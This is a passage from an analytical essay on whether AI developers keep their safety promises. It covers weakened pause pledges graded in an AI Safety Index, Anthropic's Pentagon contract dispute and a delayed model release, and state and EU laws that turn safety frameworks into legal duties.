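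Everyone could see the change, so the chance of detection again does not explain it. Google probably had more to gain and less to lose by breaking the promise than before. Governments had begun to spend heavily on military AI, and rivals were dropping similar bans. An engineer or customer who objects to military work can punish Google by moving to a competitor only if some competitor still refuses that work. Employees had pressured Google into the original promise when they had the power to embarrass the company, and nothing in its history suggests that it would have made the promise without them.

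### Four companies weaken the same promise

The fullest outside comparison of these companies is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute gathered this evidence from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

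Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. The reviewers concluded that four of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told a journalist that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors paused too, and that OpenAI had attached similar conditions. She said Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned their commitments entirely (Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Her summary leaves out the first commitment in Anthropic's appendix, which applies when the company is clearly ahead.

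The fifth company, xAI, had few commitments to weaken. The reviewers found no procedure in its framework for deciding whether to release a model that passed a threshold.

The four companies have different owners, leaders and histories, but all moved in the same direction. This suggests that the pressures they share matter more than character in deciding whether they keep such promises. If character mattered more, we might expect at least one to have held out. But the four cases are not independent. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined such frameworks everywhere. OpenAI's exception, however, came ten months before that retreat.

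Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic agrees that it dropped its pledge.

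The grades are of little help in judging which companies keep promises. Anthropic had just withdrawn its best-known commitment, yet it scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The experts were grading safety practices, and a company can have better practices than its rivals without being more likely to keep its promises. The institute also could not verify what companies reported about themselves, a problem shared by the researchers who checked the White House commitments.

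### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best candidate for a promise kept at a loss comes from the same week as Anthropic's rewrite, when the company lost its Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).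 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The commercial damage is harder to find. The company gained app users, its revenue kept growing, and it sold shares to the public on 19 November. By the end of that day investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They might have valued it more highly without the dispute. The company also could not have counted on any of this when it refused.

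Reputation can easily explain the refusal. If Anthropic's future trust is worth $24 billion, as in the example above, losing less than 1% of it would outweigh the whole contract, which was worth at most $200 million. The blacklisting made refusing more expensive. Suppose Anthropic expected it to cost $5 billion in business with the government and its contractors. Refusing would then have made financial sense only if giving way would have destroyed at least about a fifth of the value of being trusted. That is a large share, but not an absurd one for a company that recruits researchers and attracts customers partly by promising to be more careful than its rivals.

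Some details point towards disposition. Outsiders can hardly see how a military uses a model, and sometimes the developer can't either. When a journalist asked Amodei about reports linking Claude to an American strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used it. A developer interested only in appearances might have looked for vague contract language that let both sides claim victory. Anthropic accepted an open conflict with the government and was still fighting it in court months later. But concern for reputation could also explain this, because Anthropic's staff would probably have learned of a quiet concession, and some of them might have told the press. Once the dispute was public, backing down would have hurt the company more than holding firm at the start.

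How much Anthropic had promised also matters, because a narrow promise is easier to keep than a broad one, and keeping it is therefore weaker evidence of character. The institute's reviewers list Anthropic among four companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The limits it defended in February were what remained of its ban. Amodei maintained that even the reported use in Iran would not have crossed those limits, because a human made the final decision.

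That week, the same leaders, facing much the same customers and staff, gave up one commitment and defended another. A general disposition to keep their word would have led them to keep both. The reputation model predicts what they did, since a long pause might have cost tens of billions of dollars and the contract was worth a fraction of one billion. A different sort of disposition would also fit, because people may care deeply about surveillance and autonomous weapons without caring equally about every sentence in a company policy. A promisee who relies on that sort of disposition is trusting the company's values, and she needs to know whether they extend to what she was promised.

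Anthropic's most recent act of restraint apparently cost it little. On 30 November 2026 it delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news and that it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time. A company with a reputation to repair and investors who reward caution has good commercial reasons to wait six weeks. The decision may still have taken some resolve, because Anthropic's managers could not be sure how the market would react. A second delay that sent the shares down would be much better evidence of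 the company's disposition.

The company has also kept some of the smaller promises that replaced the old one. Since February it has published a list of safety goals, which it grades itself and describes as public targets, not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished one of them, an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October, almost three months early. It was only moderately confident of succeeding when it set that goal. Its behaviour resembles that of the honest firm in the model by Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, which announces only what it expects it can do. Meeting such goals builds a record of kept promises, but an opportunist could build the same record because the goals suit the company's own plans.

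### When the law backs a framework

Governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act also call for such frameworks.

Legal backing for a promise makes it harder to tell why a developer keeps it. Before 2026, a developer that followed its own framework was protecting its reputation or honouring its word. Now it may only be obeying the law, so its compliance supports neither explanation. This effect depends on the size of the penalty. If being trusted for a quarter is worth $1 billion to a developer, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of that. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover,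 according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or the value of being trusted for two quarters. A fine that large could deter a breach that concern for reputation alone would not.

The Californian law still lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to stop companies from secretly ignoring their policies than from openly rewriting them, as Anthropic did. It may even encourage rewriting, since leaving an ambitious pledge in place becomes riskier once a court can enforce it. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, and it meets its legal duties mainly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its promises in the Responsible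 Scaling Policy that go beyond those duties are still voluntary, so we can still learn something about its motives from how it treats them.

The September 2026 accord with the White House also remains voluntary, but the six companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Even an opportunist would meet the December deadline, because hiring an auditor is cheap and journalists will notice if a company misses it. A company that published an auditor's damaging findings before an important release would give promisees much better evidence than one that only met the deadline.
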